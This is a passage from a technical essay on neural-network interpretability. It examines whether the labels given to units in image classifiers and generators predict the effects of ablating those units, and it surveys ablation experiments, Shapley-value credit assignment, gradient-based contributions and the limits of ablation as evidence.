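The selectivity index is a ratio, so it does not depend on how active a unit is, and the faintest unit in the table gets a perfect score. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) measures selectivity and magnitude separately. It defines selectivity as a unit's average activation for a class minus its average for other classes, which gives the table's first unit a score of 4 and the faint one 0.02. It defines magnitude as the unit's average activation over all images.

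1. Divide a layer's units into four equal groups by selectivity for one class.
2. Divide each group into four by magnitude, which gives 16 equal groups.
3. Zero all the units in one group.
4. Record how many places the correct class falls in the network's ranking of classes, averaged over images of that class.
5. Repeat for every group, layer and class.

The ablations covered 50 classes in AlexNet and eight classes each in VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101. In all four networks, removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage on average. In AlexNet and VGG-16, removing most other groups had little effect. The size of the effect varied greatly between classes. Removing the most important group in one AlexNet layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while removing any group in any layer lowered "junco", a bird, by no more than 60.

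Hayne and colleagues also trained a simple read-out on each group of units to see how well it could identify the class. The read-outs did well both on units that responded most to the class and on units that responded much less to it than to other classes. Removing the second kind had no effect on recognising the class, so the network did not need the class information in those units for that task.

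Activity may seem important partly because of how ablation works. Zeroing a unit that usually outputs 6 is a much bigger change than zeroing one that outputs 0.02, so active units will tend to look important whatever their function. A fairer comparison would lower the units in every group by the same amount. If lowering the selective, active group still did the most damage, selectivity would be a better explanation. The ranking also covers only images of the chosen class, so it does not show whether the damage to other classes was as large.

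### The units that matter for ski resorts

The best-known ablation results come from Bau and colleagues' 2020 study, which used a segmentation model to label the units of a VGG-16 scene classifier. They removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer one at a time and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from all other scenes, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They then removed the most important units together.

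| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The team ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on new ones, so the result isn't an artifact of the images used for ranking. Across classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by just 3.6 points.

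The four most important units for ski resorts had the labels "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree". This supports the labels less strongly than it seems to, because the researchers chose units by their importance and then found that the labels made sense, while premise 4 goes from labels to importance. To show that labels predict importance, they would have had to use the labels to pick the units that ought to matter for ski resorts, and then remove those units.

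The order matters because a label can easily seem sensible afterwards. "Sky", "fence", "person" and "bench" would also have seemed reasonable for a ski resort, and the layer might contain other units labelled "snow" or "tree" whose removal makes no difference to ski resorts. A simple check would be to give people the list of 512 labels, ask them to choose the 20 units that matter most for each scene, and compare the damage from removing those units with the damage from removing the true top 20 and 20 random units.

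Bau and colleagues found that, across the whole layer, units that were among the four most important for many classes tended to match their concepts more closely, as measured by IoU. A close match is therefore some evidence that a unit matters, but it doesn't show that the unit matters for the reason its label suggests.

### Removing trees from generated pictures

The same study includes an experiment that does start from labels. It used a generator network that turns random numbers into pictures of churches. The researchers ranked the units of one layer by how well their activity matched the trees in the pictures, then removed the top 20. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. In the examples shown, buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in walls and windows that trees had hidden.

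The researchers also switched units on. When they forced 20 "door" units to a high value at one spot on a building, a door in a fitting style usually appeared. Doing the same in the sky or on a tree almost never produced a door, so the effect of these units depends on the values of the other units.

Labels predicted the effects of ablation well here, but a generator is a favourable case because its units act before the picture exists. A unit whose activity matches the trees in the picture cannot be responding to them, so it must either help to produce them or accompany units that do. A classifier's units respond to an existing picture, so a match between a unit and trees doesn't show how the unit affects later processing. Almost half of the tree area also remained after ablation, which means that other units can produce trees too.

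### Flipping predictions with class labels

The strongest favourable evidence for a classifier comes from the small CNN that Chouman and colleagues used in their study of explanations. It has three convolutional layers with 224 filters in all, trained on CIFAR-10. They labelled each filter with the classes that activate it, using a score based on how unevenly its activity is spread over the ten classes. (The formula in the paper gives a filter the same score for every class, so the ranking of classes must come from something else, probably the average activations.)

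They selected a filter for a target class only if the filter scored highest for that class. This rule matters because some filters respond to several classes. Filter 81 in the last layer, for example, scored 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. In early trials, amplifying such shared filters to change the network's prediction from dog to cat sometimes increased its confidence in dog.

They then ran two tests, with eight filters at a time.

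| Test | Filters chosen by label | Random filters |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify the target class's filters in an image of another class: share of trials in which the prediction changed to the target | 76.3% | 6.7% |
| Zero a class's filters: loss of accuracy on images of that class | 38.3 points | 3.6 points |

The first test covered all 90 pairs of classes at three strengths, for a total of 270 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the probability of the target class also rose by more than 0.1. Ranking filters by selectivity without the top-class rule succeeded in 58.9% of trials, so both the statistic and how it was used mattered. In the second test, ablating the chosen filters did clearly more damage than ablating random ones for every class except deer, where the difference was only 4.7 points.

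In this experiment, unlike the ski-resort one, units were chosen by a statistic of their activity and their effects were then measured. The result supports premise 4 for these labels, but there are several reasons not to generalise far.

The researchers multiplied the filters' activity by 30, 50 or 70. At a factor of ten, 44% of trials succeeded, and the system's default for ordinary use is only 1.5. Multiplying a faint response by 50 shows that the filter can push the network towards a class, but not that it does so at normal strength. The ablation result is better evidence of what the network ordinarily relies on because it needs no amplification.

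The random filters may also have been too weak a control. Filters chosen because they are active on dogs will be active on the dog images in the ablation test, while many random filters will not. Given what Hayne and colleagues found about activity, a stronger control would use filters that are equally active on dogs but respond more to some other class.

The labels were also classes that the network was trained to output. Training directly favors using a unit that is active on dogs as evidence for "dog", especially in layers close to the output. It doesn't directly favor using a unit that is active on green things as evidence of greenness, because the network has no output for greenness. Islam and colleagues came closer to testing labels that aren't classes when they removed "shape" and "texture" neurons, and those labels predicted the damage poorly.

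### Sharing out credit among units

Removing one unit at a time can miss a role that two units share. Suppose a class score is *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the activations of two units and both equal 1. Removing either unit alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

Dixit and colleagues solve this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. Imagine adding the units to an empty network one by one, in some order *R*, and recording how much each improves performance when it joins. A unit's Shapley value is its average improvement over all *n*! possible orders:

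$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \big[ V(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - V(S_i(R)) \big]$$

Here *S<sub>i</sub>(R)* is the set of units that joined before unit *i*, and *V* is the network's performance with a given set of units. In the example, whichever unit joins first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

But Shapley values cannot distinguish shared roles from separate ones. If the score were 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*, each unit would again get 0.5, but now removing either would halve the score. Researchers need both the Shapley values and the single ablations to tell the two cases apart.

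The method is also slow, even with a sample of the orders. Applying it to 256 components of a large language model with 1,000 sampled orders took almost nine days on one processor. For a layer of 512 channels, 1,000 orders would require testing up to 512,000 altered networks. At 50 seconds for each pass over 50,000 images, this would take about 296 days, though using fewer images would shorten it proportionally.

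In Dixit and colleagues' digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons, training with a penalty on large weights made accuracy depend on a few neurons. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 made no difference. The size of a neuron's weights, another statistic that is easy to compute, was closely related to its contribution in networks trained with a penalty, especially one that pushes many weights to zero, but almost unrelated in small networks trained without one. How well a statistic predicts importance can therefore depend on the training method. The study did not test labels based on images.

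The simplest version of the gradient method that Melander and colleagues use multiplies a unit's activation *h<sub>j</sub>* by the effect of a small change in it on the class score *y*:

$$\text{contribution}_j = h_j \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

PURE uses the same product to trace a unit's inputs. In the example with two interchangeable units, this version fails just as single ablation does, because changing *a* slightly has no effect while *a* + *b* is above 1. The team's standard method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several steps from a baseline to the actual activations. Halfway there, *a* + *b* reaches 1 and the gradient drops from 1 to 0, so the average is 0.5 and each unit again gets half the credit.

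Unlike activations in these networks, contributions can be negative. If two channels both have an activation of 5, and the average gradients are 0.4 and −0.3, the first adds 2 to the score and the second subtracts 1.5. In the early layers of ResNet-50, the team found that the same channel usually had large positive and large negative effects in different parts of the image. This link weakened with depth, and each channel's effects tended more toward one sign. A late channel that is strongly active on images of a class can therefore mainly lower that class's score.

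To compare contributions with activations, Melander and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find groups of channels that tend to act together, once from contributions and once from activations. For each class, they removed the channels in the most closely related group. They could eliminate a class by removing fewer channels when the groups came from contributions. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on "black widow", a spider class, and left other classes mostly intact.

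So knowing what channels contribute was more useful for choosing which to remove than knowing when they are active. But the comparison used only positive contributions, so it did not test channels that inhibit a class. The contributions are also estimates from gradients, and the removals confirm these estimates.

### How far ablation can be trusted

All these experiments judge labels by ablation, which has faults of its own. Other units may do the same job as the one removed, so a lack of damage is weak evidence against a label. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this redundancy may explain why earlier ablation studies disagreed. Removing several units with the same label together, as Bau and colleagues did with tree units, reduces the problem.

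A network can sometimes produce an acceptable result another way after units are removed. In a face generator, Dixit and colleagues removed a group of filters that produced teeth, and the faces smiled with closed lips. Removing filters for brown hair made the hair blond. Someone who measured only the faces' realism would have concluded that these filters did very little. When the team removed filters for both eyes and teeth, the generator had no good substitute for eyes and left a dark patch.

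Setting a unit to zero can also put the network into a state that never occurs with real images. If a unit's activation is always between 4 and 6, later layers normally never receive a 0 from it, and some of the damage may come from this unusual value. Fixing the unit at its average of 5 would avoid the problem. But if another unit gives 0 for 95% of images and 10 for the rest, its average is 0.5, a value it never takes. Fixing it there would change its activation on every image, while zeroing it would change only 5% of them. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels at their averages did more damage than zeroing them in their CIFAR-10 networks. A compromise is to replace the unit's activation with its activation on another randomly chosen image. Each value is then realistic, although its combination with other units' activations may not be.

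The choice of task matters at least as much. Removing the same 20 units lowered accuracy by 27.9 points on ski resorts but only 0.7 points over all scenes, so the second figure alone would make the units look unimportant. Tests that use only images of one class can also miss what a unit does. If a unit stops the network from mistaking snowy mountains for ski resorts, removing it will do no harm on photographs of ski resorts, but the network will mislabel snowy mountains. In Saha and colleagues' work on recurrent networks, whether ablation revealed two separate functions also depended on whether it targeted single units or larger parts of the activity.

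Damage to the expected class also doesn't fully confirm the label. The 15-point loss on bedrooms could occur if the unit detects beds, pillows, or any wide stretch of pale fabric. An experimenter could narrow this down by ablating the unit and testing the network on photographs of bedrooms with the bed cropped out. If the unit's role is to detect beds, removing it should do little harm on these images. If the harm remains when only curtains are in view, "bed" is the wrong label for the unit's role.
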